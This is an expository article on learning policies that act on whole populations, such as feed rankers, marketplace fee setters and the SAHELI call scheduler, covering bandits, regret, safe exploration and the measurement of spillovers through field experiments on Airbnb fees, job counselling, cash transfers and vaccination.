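# Learning agents whose actions affect many people at once

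## How one learning policy acts on many people

A learning policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it changes as the results of earlier actions come in. It can control a single machine, such as a thermostat, or act on a whole population. In a population, one organisation uses the same rule to decide what each of thousands or millions of people will see, pay or receive, then updates the rule using their responses. Organisations already use such policies to order video feeds, set marketplace fees and choose which patients a health worker should phone. The theory comes mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and observing a reward, and from causal inference, the study of how to tell what an action caused.

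### Three systems

A feed ranker decides which videos a person sees next. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes one on a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users. When someone opens the app or swipes, the system narrows billions of videos to a few million candidates, scores each for that person, and sends the ten to twenty with the highest scores. The score combines predictions of how long the person will watch and whether they will like or share the video, weighted to suit the platform's business. A typical user receives about 400 videos a day, so the system gets plenty of feedback.

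A marketplace that charges a fee on each transaction has less information to learn from. *From Confounding to Learning* (Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2025) models a platform that sets a fee in every round and collects the fee times the quantity sold. The platform loses buyers if the fee is too high and margin if it is too low, but it never sees the demand curve, only the prices and quantities of completed trades. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2020) reports a field experiment in which Airbnb, a lodging marketplace that charges such a fee, raised the guest fee for some long-tenured hosts' listings and lowered it for others.

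The health programme is SAHELI, which schedules calls for the Indian non-profit ARMMAN. ARMMAN sends pregnant women and new mothers short automated voice messages, and roughly 22 percent of them drop out within three months. A call from a health worker can bring a mother back, but calls are scarce: *Finite-Horizon Single-Pull Restless Bandits* (2025) puts enrolment at about 200,000 mothers at any one time and capacity at 1,000 calls a week. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*, review the project, including a seven-week trial with 23,003 mothers. Calls that the learned policy chose cut the cumulative loss of engagement by 32 percent compared with no calls. Calling mothers in simple rotation cut it by 5 percent, which could be chance. (The direct comparison between the two schemes was less certain, with a p-value of 0.098.)

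Each member of the population is a *unit*. Most units are people, though in a fee experiment a unit may be a listing. The *policy* is the rule that turns what the operator has observed into an action for every unit. The *population state* lists the condition of every unit at one moment, and the *joint action* lists the action the policy takes on each unit. The *reward* is the number the operator wants to increase, such as watch time and likes, fee revenue, or the number of mothers who listened.

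### Bandits, exploration and regret

The simplest model of learning by acting is the bandit, named after the slot machine. The learner has several actions, or "arms", each with an unknown average reward, and pulling an arm doesn't affect any arm's later rewards. *Billion-Scale Thumbnail Optimization for Uncurated Short-Form Videos via Multi-Armed Bandits* (Han, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Google engineers built to choose the still image advertising each of billions of short videos. The system extracts a few frames from a video and treats each frame as an arm. The reward is 1 if the viewer goes on to watch and 0 if not.

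Their method, Thompson sampling, keeps a probability distribution over each frame's success rate. In its simplest form, every rate from 0 to 1 starts out equally likely, written as Beta(1, 1). Each success adds one to the first number, and each failure adds one to the second. If the system has shown frame A ten times and three viewers watched, A has Beta(4, 8), with a mean of one third. Frame B, with one success in two showings, has Beta(2, 2), which has a higher mean but a much wider spread. For the next viewer, the system draws one random number from each distribution and shows the frame with the larger draw. It often tries frames with little data, but does so less as evidence accumulates.

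*Exploration* means choosing an action to learn from it, even though another action currently looks better. Han and colleagues found that showing frames at random, which explores without using what is learned, lowered their main click-through measure by 0.86 percent compared with the old practice of using one fixed frame from the middle of the video. Thompson sampling raised it by 1.72 percent. A marketplace may have to explore too. Ai and colleagues prove that when supply hardly varies, the platform must add deliberate noise to its fee to learn demand. The noise shrinks in proportion to t^(−1/4), where t is the round number, so by round 10,000 it is a tenth of its initial size. Because of the noise, some buyers pay more than the platform's best guess at the right fee, and others pay less.

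*Regret* is the reward lost compared with always having taken the best action. For a population, Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Network Interference*, first average the rewards of all units under a joint action **a**, and call that average r̄(**a**). Regret after T rounds is then

Regret(T) = Σₜ [ r̄(**a***) − r̄(**a**ₜ) ], summed over t = 1, …, T,

where **a*** is the best joint action and **a**ₜ the one the learner took. If regret grows more slowly than T, the loss per round falls towards zero. In the marketplace with stable supply it grows roughly as √T, so a hundred times as many rounds bring about ten times the loss. The choice of comparison matters a good deal here. A learner can do well against the best single action for everybody and still do badly against **a***, which may treat every unit differently.

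### When actions have lasting effects

A bandit is a poor model of a telephone call whose effect lasts for weeks. The usual model for such cases is a Markov decision process (MDP). *Pilot Experimentation for Safe Exploration and Side-Effects Avoidance* (Åslund and Lomuscio, 2024) defines an MDP as a set of states with a starting state, a set of actions, a reward, and a transition function P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s. The next state depends only on the current state and action. Typically the developer knows the states and actions in advance, and the learner must learn the transition probabilities and rewards.

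SAHELI models each mother as a small MDP. Her state is "engaging" in a week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and "not engaging" otherwise. The action is whether the programme calls her, and the reward is 1 for an engaging week. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mother who has stopped listening returns next week with probability 0.1 without a call and 0.4 with one, and that once listening she continues from week to week with probability 0.9. The call adds an average of 0.3 engaging weeks in the next week alone. Its effect in each later week is 0.8 times that of the week before, so the total is 0.3 / (1 − 0.8) = 1.5 engaging weeks. A bandit learner that counted only the next week's reward would undervalue the call by a factor of five.

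SAHELI's model is called a restless bandit, which is a little unfortunate because it is a collection of MDPs under a shared weekly limit on calls. "Restless" means that a mother's state can change even when nobody calls her. SAHELI estimates its probabilities from registration details and past listening records, so much of its learning happens before the calls go out. In marketplaces, part of the state may be hidden, so *Pricing, Matching, and Bundling* (2026) uses a partially observed MDP, in which buyers' knowledge of sellers affects what they do but the platform cannot see it.

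### How the choices multiply

With three mothers, A, B and C, and two actions, call or no call, the programme can call nobody, A, B, C, A and B, A and C, B and C, or all three. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 joint actions. With k actions for each of n people, there are kⁿ joint actions. For the 200,000 mothers on ARMMAN's rolls, 2ⁿ has about 60,000 digits. The limit on calls reduces the number of choices, but the number of ways to pick 1,000 mothers out of 200,000 still has more than 2,700 digits.

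No learner can try every joint action. Agarwal and colleagues show that a standard bandit algorithm that treats each joint action as a separate arm has regret of order √(kⁿT). They also show that no algorithm can avoid the exponential factor without some assumption about who affects whom. *Graph-Dependent Regret Bounds in Multi-Armed Bandits with Interference* (2025) gives √(kⁿT/n) for the standard method, which is smaller but no more useful for large n.

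Assumptions about structure reduce the number of probabilities to estimate. Each of the three mothers is either engaging or not, and each is either called or not, so there are eight population states, eight joint actions and 64 combinations of the two. A general MDP needs a distribution over the eight next states for each combination. Each distribution has seven free probabilities, because the eight must sum to 1, so the total is 448. If each mother's next state depends only on her own state and whether she is called, the model needs only four probabilities per mother, or 12 in total. *Scalable Policy Maximization Under Network Interference* (2025) accordingly treats interference, the effect of one unit's treatment on another's outcome, as partly a problem of dimension.

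The operator can also give everyone the same action, which leaves k choices no matter how large the population is. *Empowering Epidemic Response* (2026) describes a learner that sets a mix of nine public-health measures for a whole country, balancing the spread of infection against unemployment. A uniform policy cannot adapt to differences between people.

### Two settings that look similar

Suppose a thousand households each own a thermostat that learns the household's habits. Each thermostat is a separate learner with its own reward, so a mistake it learns affects only that house. If the electricity company instead controls all the thermostats with one learned policy, a wrong inference from a few houses can make the rest too cold.

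A single policy, whose one operator picks the whole joint action, is also easy to confuse with a contest between several learners that have different objectives. In such a contest, the outcome depends on how the learners adapt to one another. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2024) studies the social harm that can result when many utility-maximising agents learn in one environment, and its applications include pollution permits. *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2022) gives the example of autonomous cars that minimise travel time and crowd out the remaining human drivers.

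The term "agents" can be confusing because Adams, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Multi-Agent Combinatorial Bandits with Nonstationary Rewards*, use it for the people whom one decision maker selects for a health intervention or an advertisement. People may also respond strategically to a single learner. In Ai and colleagues' model, a buyer who knows that the platform is learning may hold back purchases to lower future fees. If buyers are as patient as the platform, no algorithm can make regret grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so the model assumes that buyers are less patient.

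### Safe exploration and side effects

Research on safe reinforcement learning mostly started with one machine in one environment. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses a cleaning robot to illustrate two problems in the field. *Safe exploration* means learning by trial while avoiding trials that would cause irreversible harm or more harm than their lessons justify. The robot may experiment with mopping strategies but must not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. A *side effect* is a consequence of the policy that its reward does not measure. A robot rewarded only for moving a box will probably knock over a vase in its path, because doing so does not lower its reward.

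*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) made the first idea precise by requiring that the system be able to return. A policy is δ-safe if, when the operator recalls the system, some return policy can bring it to its starting state with probability at least δ. A novice helicopter pilot who stays low enough to land at any moment meets this condition. Most earlier algorithms assumed *ergodicity*, which means that some policy leads from any state to any other, so the system can recover from every mistake. This assumption fails for real helicopters because they can crash.

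*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, reports that most methods for dealing with side effects compare the world with what it would have been had the agent done nothing. When an agent acts on a population, it is often unclear what doing nothing would mean. For SAHELI it means making no calls, and the trial included a group that received none. A feed ranker, however, has to show something, and even a plain chronological order affects what people watch. A marketplace could use either a zero fee or last month's fee as its baseline, and the two would give different estimates of the harm.

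In a 2022 field experiment, the platform that Luo and colleagues studied boosted videos of celebrities telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. A randomly chosen tenth of users got the boost between 1 and 5 a.m. Late-night use among them rose by 14.75 percent, and overall engagement stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended. Luo and colleagues think the campaign acted as unplanned exploration. In their view, the ranker had been showing some users less celebrity content than they would watch, and their response to the reminders corrected this. The randomised comparison supports the rise, but the evidence for the mechanism is more indirect and comes from changes in the feeds and from which users responded most. Any sleep that people lost was a side effect, since watch time, likes and shares do not measure it.

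### Why there is usually no simulator and no reset

Engineers often avoid dangerous trials by training in a simulator. Amodei and colleagues recommend doing as much exploration there as possible, though they expect some real-world exploration will always be necessary. A simulator of people has to be built largely from records of how they behaved under earlier policies, and those records include few responses to actions the policies rarely took. If a ranker seldom shows someone a certain kind of video, the logs contain almost nothing about how that person would react to it.

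Marketplace records can mislead. Ai and colleagues note that when supply is stable, regressing quantity on price can produce an upward-sloping demand curve, because supply, demand and the fee jointly determine both. A simulator built on that curve would predict higher sales at higher prices. People outside the model also adapt. The Center for Human-Compatible AI gives the example of news editors who write more sensational headlines once a recommender rewards clicks. Han and colleagues argue that a bandit needs live evaluation because it decides what viewers see and learns from their responses.

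Resets are even scarcer, because nobody can return a mother who has lost trust in a health programme to her state before the experiment, the way a video game can be restarted. Åslund and Lomuscio show why this matters in a toy simulation of a recommender with three people (a regular user, a child and a moderator), which assumes for illustration that recommendations can polarise. In one version, any policy eventually brings the system back to its starting state, and their algorithm converges on the best policy that the safety rules permit. In the other, a user who reaches the most extreme state never leaves it. No algorithm can guarantee convergence in that version, but an algorithm can still limit the risk of harm.

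### What a population adds

An operator with many units has to consider whether they affect one another. If Airbnb raises the fee on one flat, guests may book another, so the second flat's bookings depend on the first flat's fee. Researchers call this a spillover, or interference, and it undoes the reduction from 448 numbers to 12.

Regret as defined above averages over everyone, so it can be low even when one group bears most of the failed trials. The part of the loss that falls on a group is its *group regret*, and an operator who tracks only the average will not see it.

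*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy which maximises the expected outcome across a population may leave some individuals worse off than the status quo would. This is a reason to want a safety guarantee for each person, but such a guarantee does not determine how many people are likely to be harmed at once. Suppose each of 1,000 people has a 1 percent chance of serious harm. If the harms are independent, about ten people will be harmed, and it is almost certain that at least one will. If all the harm would come from one shared error, there is a 99 percent chance that nobody is harmed and a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 are.

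## Spillovers between people and how they are measured

A health programme that phones a mother needs to know whether she would have listened anyway. Statisticians call her two possible results *potential outcomes*, written Y(1) if the programme phones her and Y(0) if it doesn't. Nobody can observe both for the same woman in the same week, so researchers phone a random half of a large group and compare the average results of the two halves.

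This works only if each mother's result depends only on her own call. If mothers talk to each other, a call to one may bring her neighbour back as well. Then Y(0) is no longer a single number, because what a mother does without a call depends on who else got one.

### Potential outcomes for a whole population

To allow for this, let zᵢ be 1 if unit i receives the treatment and 0 if it doesn't, let **z** = (z₁, …, zₙ) list the treatments for the whole population, and let Yᵢ(**z**) be unit i's outcome under that list. With three mothers, each has eight potential outcomes, one for every joint action. Under the *no-interference assumption*, Yᵢ(**z**) depends only on zᵢ, so each mother is back to two potential outcomes. This assumption is one of two parts of what the statistician Donald Rubin named the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA. The other part is that the treatment comes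 in a single version, so it makes no difference which health worker phones.

An operator deciding whether to extend a policy to everyone needs the *full-rollout effect*, the difference in average outcome between treating everyone and treating no one:

τ = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Yᵢ(1, …, 1) − Yᵢ(0, …, 0) ].

Papers on online platforms usually call it the total or global treatment effect. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) describes the two parts that make it up. The *direct effect* on a unit is what happens when its own treatment changes and everyone else's stays fixed. The *spillover*, or indirect effect, is what happens when other units' treatments change and its own stays fixed. To see that they add up, imagine rolling the policy out to everybody except unit i, and then to unit i:

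Yᵢ(all) − Yᵢ(none) = [ Yᵢ(all) − Yᵢ(all but i) ] + [ Yᵢ(all but i) − Yᵢ(none) ].

The first bracket is a direct effect and the second is a spillover.

The direct and indirect effects of a treatment both depend on how many people are already treated. A vaccine does less for someone whose neighbours are all immune than for someone whose neighbours are all infectious, so a population doesn't have one direct effect that holds at every level of coverage. *Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects under Interference* (2021) deals with this by averaging both effects over the treatment patterns that a single experiment can produce. When each unit's treatment is randomized independently, the two averages sum to the rate at which the average outcome changes as everyone's chance of treatment rises. An operator who treats 10 percent of people can therefore learn whether treating 11 percent would be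 better, but judging whether to treat everyone requires much more extrapolation.

### Two tests with the wrong answer

Suppose a flat's monthly bookings are

Yᵢ = 10 − 2zᵢ + z̄,

where zᵢ = 1 if the platform has raised the fee on flat i, and z̄ is the share of all flats with the higher fee. A flat loses two bookings when its own fee rises. It gains up to one when other fees rise, because some guests switch to it. With no increases, every flat gets 10 bookings. If the platform raises every fee, each gets 10 − 2 + 1 = 9, so the full-rollout effect is −1.

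Now the platform runs an ordinary test and raises the fee on a random half of the flats. The treated flats get 10 − 2 + 0.5 = 8.5 bookings and the control flats get 10 + 0.5 = 10.5. The estimated effect is −2, twice the true loss, because the control flats picked up some of the bookings that the treated flats lost.

For the opposite case, suppose the treatment is a health message that people pass on to their friends, and the outcome is

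Yᵢ = 10 + zᵢ + z̄.

Giving the programme to everyone raises the average from 10 to 12, an effect of +2. In a test on half the population, recipients average 11.5 and the others 10.5, so the measured effect is only +1. The control group also gets some of the benefit, so the test underestimates the programme's effect by half.

Both examples are cases of a linear model that Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, the published version of the Airbnb fee study, use to think about spillovers:

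Yᵢ = α + βzᵢ + γρᵢ + noise.

Here ρᵢ is the share of unit i's competitors or neighbours who receive the treatment. A full rollout changes outcomes by β + γ. A test that randomises unit by unit estimates only β, because treated and untreated units have, on average, the same share of treated neighbours, so γ drops out of the comparison. A test ten times as large has the same bias but a narrower confidence interval, which is arguably worse because the result looks more trustworthy.

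If β and γ have the same sign, the test understates the effect. Holtz and colleagues expect this in many social networks, where people tend to copy their friends. If the signs differ, as they expect when sellers compete, the test overstates the effect, or gets its direction wrong if γ is larger in magnitude than β.

A test can more easily get the direction of an effect wrong when the outcome is money. In the flats example, if the platform earns €10 per booking before the increase and €12 after it, a full rollout raises its revenue per flat from 10 × €10 = €100 to 9 × €12 = €108. In the half-and-half test, treated flats bring in 8.5 × €12 = €102 and untreated flats 10.5 × €10 = €105. The test therefore shows a loss of €3 per flat, although a full rollout would gain the platform €8 per flat.

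In *Price Experimentation and Interference*, Johari, Page and Weintraub (2023) prove that, in a standard pricing model, an experiment can make a profitable price increase look unprofitable but never makes an unprofitable one look profitable. The errors therefore all push the platform towards prices that are too low for its own profit. When they put published estimates for Airbnb markets in large US cities into the model, the error was possible in every market if the test randomised listings. This makes the mistake plausible at realistic values, but doesn't show whether Airbnb ever made it.

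### Assumptions about who affects whom

If anyone's treatment can affect anyone else in any way, an experiment cannot estimate the average effect of being in a given situation, because each joint action puts every person in a unique situation and the experimenter observes only one joint action. To estimate such an effect, the experimenter has to assume that some kinds of spillover do not occur.

Apart from assuming no interference at all, the strictest common assumption is *partial interference*, which means that treatments spill over within separate groups, such as villages or households, but never between them. Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran built their influential 2008 analysis on it. Even under this assumption, each person in a village of 100 has 2¹⁰⁰ potential outcomes, about 10³⁰. Researchers therefore often add the assumption that only the share of treated neighbours matters,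 not who they are. This reduces the number to 200, one for each combination of a person's own treatment (yes or no) and the number of treated neighbours (0 to 99).

*Neighbourhood interference* drops the assumption of separate groups. The experimenter maps a network and assumes that a person's outcome depends only on their own treatment and the treatments of those directly linked to them. Someone with ten friends has 2¹¹ = 2,048 potential outcomes. Partial interference is the special case where everyone in a group is linked to all its other members and to nobody outside it. The more general assumption suits friendships better, since they rarely form closed groups, but the experimenter needs to know the network. *Sensitivity analysis for contamination in egocentric-network randomized trials with interference* points out that mapping a complete network is often difficult and expensive.

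The most general approach is the *exposure mapping*. Aronow and Samii (2013), in *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference*, define it as a function f(**z**, θᵢ) that takes the whole treatment list and some facts θᵢ about unit i, such as who its friends are, and returns the unit's *exposure*. The assumption is that nothing else about **z** matters:

if f(**z**, θᵢ) = f(**z**′, θᵢ), then Yᵢ(**z**) = Yᵢ(**z**′).

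The earlier assumptions all fit this form. As *Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings* (2021) notes, even the assumption of no interference corresponds to an exposure mapping, with two exposures that depend only on the unit's own treatment. The framework is general, but any particular mapping may be very restrictive. Aronow and Samii use one with just four exposures, defined by whether a student takes part in a programme and whether the student has a friend who does.

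Comparing the average outcomes of these four groups would be a mistake, because popular students are more likely to have a friend in the programme. If 10 percent of students take part, a student with one friend has about a 10 percent chance of a participating friend, and a student with ten friends has about 65 percent. Popular students may also differ in the outcome. But the experimenter ran the lottery and can therefore calculate πᵢ(d), the probability that student i ends up with exposure d. Each observed outcome then gets a weight of one over that probability:

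μ̂(d) = (1/N) Σ Yᵢ / πᵢ(d), summed over the students who had exposure d.

In the weighted estimate, a student with a one-in-ten chance of the exposure counts ten times. In a simulation on real friendship networks from American schools, the simple comparison overstated the effect of having a treated friend by 0.42 after-school activities, when the true effect was about half an activity. The weighted estimate had no visible bias.

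Aronow and Samii then applied the method to a field experiment with 56 middle schools, half of which hosted an anti-conflict programme. In each host school, half of the eligible students were invited by lottery to meetings about conflict and exclusion. The outcome was whether a student reported wearing the programme's wristband, which almost no eligible student did in schools without the programme. Taking part raised the probability by about 30 percentage points. Among eligible students who did not take part, having a friend who did raised it by about 15 points. For those who neither took part nor had a friend who did, the estimate was 6 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. Comparing participants with their classmates would have missed much of the benefit.

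If the mapping leaves out some kind of spillover, the weighted estimate can still be interpreted as an average over the treatment patterns that this particular lottery tends to produce. This is a problem for rollout because, unless the mapping is right, an experiment that invites a tenth of students contains no information about schools where everyone attends.

### Designs that reduce the error

*Cluster randomisation* gives the same treatment to whole groups of units that affect each other. To see what it does in the linear model, suppose a share s of each flat's competitors belongs to its own cluster, and the platform treats half the clusters at random. For a treated flat, the expected share of treated competitors is s + (1 − s)/2. For an untreated flat it is (1 − s)/2. These differ by s, so the test reports

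β + sγ.

If all competition stays inside clusters, s = 1 and the test gives the right answer. If the clusters are random, s is close to zero and the test does no better than the ordinary one. In the example with β = −2 and γ = 1, the true value is −1. The ordinary test gives −2, and clusters that contain 80 percent of the competition give −1.2.

Holtz and colleagues prove that clustering never increases the bias in a linear model where all direct effects share one sign and all spillovers share one sign. A uniform fee increase plausibly meets this condition, but the guarantee doesn't cover a learned pricing tool that raises demand for some sellers and lowers it for others. This limits the result's use for studying learning policies, which usually treat people differently.

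Clustering also makes estimates less precise. Flats in one town have good and bad weeks at the same time, so a thousand flats in one cluster give less information than a thousand scattered ones.

A *two-stage design* measures the spillover instead of trying to remove it. As *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) describes it, the experimenter randomly picks what share of each group to treat, then randomly picks which members to treat. In the fee example, suppose the groups are towns that share no guests. Flats get 10 bookings in towns where no fee has risen and 9 in towns where every fee has. In towns where half the fees have risen, the untreated flats get 10.5. The spillover on those flats is +0.5, measured against flats in the untreated towns, and the full-rollout effect is −1, the difference between the fully treated and untreated towns. The design needs many groups, and it fails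 if guests move between towns, because fee rises in one town can then affect bookings in an untreated one.

Marketplaces can also use *two-sided randomisation*, because they have both buyers and sellers. The platform assigns both groups at random and applies the treatment only when a treated buyer meets a treated seller. Holtz and colleagues report that earlier work found this to reduce bias with little loss of precision. It works only for changes that the platform can apply to a single buyer-seller pair. A rental platform can show one guest a higher fee on one flat, but a host with a new pricing tool will set the same price for everybody, and a new search algorithm affects everything a guest sees.

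*Switchback* experiments treat the whole market for some periods and nobody for others, in random order. Treated and untreated units never mix within a period, so competition between them cannot distort the comparison. But effects carry over from one period to the next. Airbnb guests often come back over days or weeks before they book, and a guest who sees the high fee on Monday may book at the low fee on Tuesday. Carryover would be worse for calls to mothers. If the effect of a call shrinks by a fifth each week, four-fifths of it remains in the first week without calls. Longer periods help, but they leave fewer periods to compare. People may also object to fees that keep changing.

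Some corrections change the calculation rather than the design of the experiment. Johari and colleagues show that a platform can remove the bias from an ordinary price test if exactly half the units get the new price, because the two halves are then symmetric. This result relies on their model of the market and on small price changes. No method here is best for every purpose, and all of them are harder to use when a learner keeps changing whom it treats. The arms of a test can also affect each other even when the people in them are kept separate, as when two ranking algorithms share training data.

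### The Airbnb fee experiment

Most of this work is theory and simulation, which leaves open whether spillovers in real markets are large enough to matter. Holtz and colleagues tested this by running two experiments at once on Airbnb, one that randomised individual listings and one that randomised clusters of listings, and comparing the results. They took the idea of an "experiment over experiments" from an earlier study on LinkedIn.

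To group competing listings into clusters, the researchers first trained a model on records of which listings guests viewed in the same search session. The model gave each listing a position in a 16-dimensional space, with listings that guests tend to view together placed close to each other. An algorithm then split this space repeatedly until no cluster held more than 1,000 listings. In a randomly chosen 25 percent of the clusters, the researchers assigned each listing to a higher or lower guest fee by a separate coin toss. In the other 75 percent, one coin toss decided the fee for the whole cluster.

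The experiment ran from 16 to 21 March 2019 and covered 2,602,782 listings, about half with a fee increase and half with a fee cut. About a month later Airbnb swapped the two groups for a week, to make up for any harm to hosts.

| | Randomised by listing | Randomised by cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Share of clusters | 25% | 75% |
| Listings | 647,377 | 1,955,405 |
| Estimated effect on bookings per listing | −0.345 | −0.277 |
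| Standard error | 0.013 | 0.012 |

The ordinary test estimated a loss of 0.345 bookings per listing. Clustering reduced that estimated loss by 0.068, or 19.76 percent, plus or minus 9.06 percentage points. Airbnb had the researchers multiply all booking counts by an undisclosed constant, so these figures aren't actual booking counts, but this doesn't affect the percentage.

Holtz and colleagues treat the 20 percent as a lower bound on the bias, because some competition crosses cluster boundaries. In the linear model, β is −0.345 and β + sγ is −0.277, so sγ is 0.068. If the clusters contained only half of the competition, γ would be 0.136 and the true effect would be −0.209, which means the ordinary test would have overstated the loss by about two-thirds. Nobody knows what share of the competition the clusters actually contained. Two earlier studies of online marketplaces, by Blake and Coey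 and by Fradkin, reported overstatements of up to 100 percent.

The spillover probably came from guests comparing listings rather than hosts watching each other, since only about a fifth of hosts ran even one search in their own area in the month before the experiment. If so, the bias should be larger where many rooms are empty, because a guest put off by one fee can easily book elsewhere. The estimated bias was 28.65 percent where demand was low relative to supply and 12.05 percent where it was high, but the difference was not statistically significant.

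Randomising by cluster reduces statistical power. The cluster arm had three times as many listings as the other arm but almost the same standard error. Since precision usually grows with the square root of the sample size, each listing in the cluster arm provided roughly two-fifths as much information as a listing randomised on its own. The researchers had already run a similar experiment with a milder price change, also on millions of listings, but it lacked the power to detect any interference. A smaller platform would be unlikely to be able to measure the bias this way, even if its bias were just as large.

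### Job counselling in France

Public programmes offer some of the best evidence on spillovers, because researchers have randomised whole towns and villages. Spillovers can be good or bad. In *Understanding the role and importance of spillover effects*, J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised evaluations, describes a US trial that sent warning letters to doctors who prescribed unusually large amounts of antipsychotic drugs to patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. The doctors cut back for both those patients and their privately insured patients. J-PAL also warns that where jobs are scarce, job training may only move jobs from one person to another.

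In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) tested whether helping some job seekers makes it harder for others to find work. The French government paid private agencies to help young graduates who had been out of work for at least six months. A caseworker was supposed to meet each graduate weekly. In a two-stage design, the researchers assigned each of 235 local labour markets a share of graduates to be offered help (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent), then drew those graduates at random. Most of the analysis uses 11,806 people who answered a survey eight months later and had not reported being employed at the start.

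Graduates with an offer were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than graduates without one in the same areas. An ordinary trial would have measured only this difference, and the programme would have looked like a modest success. But the graduates without an offer were 2.1 points less likely to have a long-term job than graduates in areas with no programme. The net gain from an offer was therefore 2.5 − 2.1 = 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

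Only 43 percent of the unemployed graduates who were offered counselling took it up, and those who did gained more. Crépon and colleagues estimate that for every 1,000 people counselled, 36 found a long-term job because of it, while 48 of the about 2,300 eligible graduates in the same areas who were not counselled lost out on one. Ignoring these spillovers would have put the programme's gain at 57 jobs per 1,000 people. The researchers warn against taking the net loss of 12 jobs literally, since the confidence interval includes zero, but they find no evidence of a net gain. By twelve months, the counselled graduates no longer had an advantage over their neighbours.

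I find the displacement believable, but the evidence for it is weaker than the arithmetic suggests. The 2.1-point figure is significant only at the 10 percent level. The effect appears among men but not women, which the researchers hadn't expected and couldn't fully explain. Displacement should also grow with the share of people who get an offer, and the data show no clear sign that it did. That may be because eligible graduates made up only 19 percent of young job seekers, so raising the treatment share from 25 to 75 percent changed the treated share of the competition by less than ten points. The strongest support for displacement is that the effect was large in depressed areas during the recession, where graduates without an offer were 7.7 points less likely to find long-term work. One would expect this if people were competing for a limited number of jobs.

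Further losses may have gone unmeasured. The surveys did not cover older and less educated job seekers, who could not join the programme but may have wanted the same jobs.

### Cash transfers in Kenya

Giving money to some households could also harm their neighbours, for instance by driving up prices. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues studied this in rural western Kenya in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (2022). The charity GiveDirectly, which one of the researchers co-founded, gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households. The sample had 653 villages, and the payments came to over 15 percent of local GDP in treated villages during the peak year.

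The researchers randomised at two levels. They divided the area into 68 groups of villages and assigned 33 to high intensity and 35 to low. Two-thirds of the villages in high-intensity groups received transfers, compared with one-third in low-intensity groups. Within a treated village, every eligible household received the money, and households were eligible if they had a thatched roof.

Eighteen months after the transfers began, households that had received nothing were spending 13 percent more per year, roughly the same gain as recipients. A researcher who used these neighbours as a control group could easily have concluded that the transfers had no effect on spending. The neighbours' extra income seems to have come mainly from wages, as recipients spent money at local businesses, which then paid their workers more. Prices rose by only 0.1 percent on average. Each dollar transferred added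 about $2.50 to the local economy.

Spillovers in this study crossed between clusters. Much of the effect on businesses depended on how many transfers went to nearby villages, not just on whether a business's own village got them. The average household lived within two kilometres of seven other villages. Egger and colleagues conclude that the common practice of randomising villages and assuming no spillovers between them may be wrong in densely populated areas. In the linear model, s was well below 1, and since the spillovers were positive, comparing treated and untreated villages would understate the benefit.

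Donors from outside the region paid for everything, so nobody in the area was taxed for it. A national programme would have to raise the money, and the people who paid would cut their own spending, so I would be wary of applying the 2.5 to it. Miguel (2025), one of the Kenya researchers, notes that cash transfers can also affect politics, social norms and armed conflict, which surveys of spending and prices won't measure.

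### Vaccinating children against influenza

Vaccines are the classic case of a helpful spillover, because a person who doesn't catch a disease can't pass it on. Loeb and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of Influenza Vaccination of Children on Infection Rates in Hutterite Communities*, tested this in Canadian colonies of Hutterites, a religious group that lives in small farming communities. They randomly assigned each colony to either a flu vaccine or a hepatitis A vaccine, which does nothing against flu, and vaccinated 947 children and adolescents.

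People who did not get the study vaccine were less likely to catch flu if they lived in the flu-vaccine colonies. According to NEJM Clinician, laboratory tests confirmed flu in 39 of 1,271 such people in those colonies (3.1 percent), compared with 80 of 1,055 in the hepatitis-vaccine colonies (7.6 percent). The trial's estimate of the indirect protection was 61 percent. If the trial had instead vaccinated half the children within each colony, those children would have protected the control group too, and the vaccine would have looked less useful than it was.

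Colonies make good clusters because they are fairly isolated, unlike city neighbourhoods. *Re-evaluating herd protection by Vi typhoid vaccine in a cluster randomized trial* examines a trial that randomised 80 clusters in the slums of Kolkata and found 44 percent indirect protection against typhoid, with a confidence interval from 2 to 69 percent. The researchers suspected that infections from outside the clusters had hidden part of the effect, so they analysed the innermost quarter of households in each cluster separately. Total protection, meaning the direct and indirect effects together, was 82 percent in those households and 61 percent across whole clusters. The confidence intervals for these two figures overlap a lot, and there were too few inner households to estimate the indirect effect alone.

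A vaccine may not protect the neighbours of vaccinated people, even when an earlier one did. *The association between vaccine coverage and herd protection* (Zhang, Ahmmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that indirect protection from the newer typhoid conjugate vaccine has been negligible. This may be because the programmes vaccinated only children, leaving too many other people able to spread the disease.

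## Spillovers through shared training data

Users of a video app can affect each other through shared training data, much as households in a Kenyan village do through a shared market and flats in one town do through shared guests. The users may have nothing in common except the ranker that picks their videos. Suppose someone in Lisbon watches a new cooking video to the end. The platform adds this to its training data, the updated ranker predicts that similar viewers will finish the video too, and someone in São Paulo sees it that evening.

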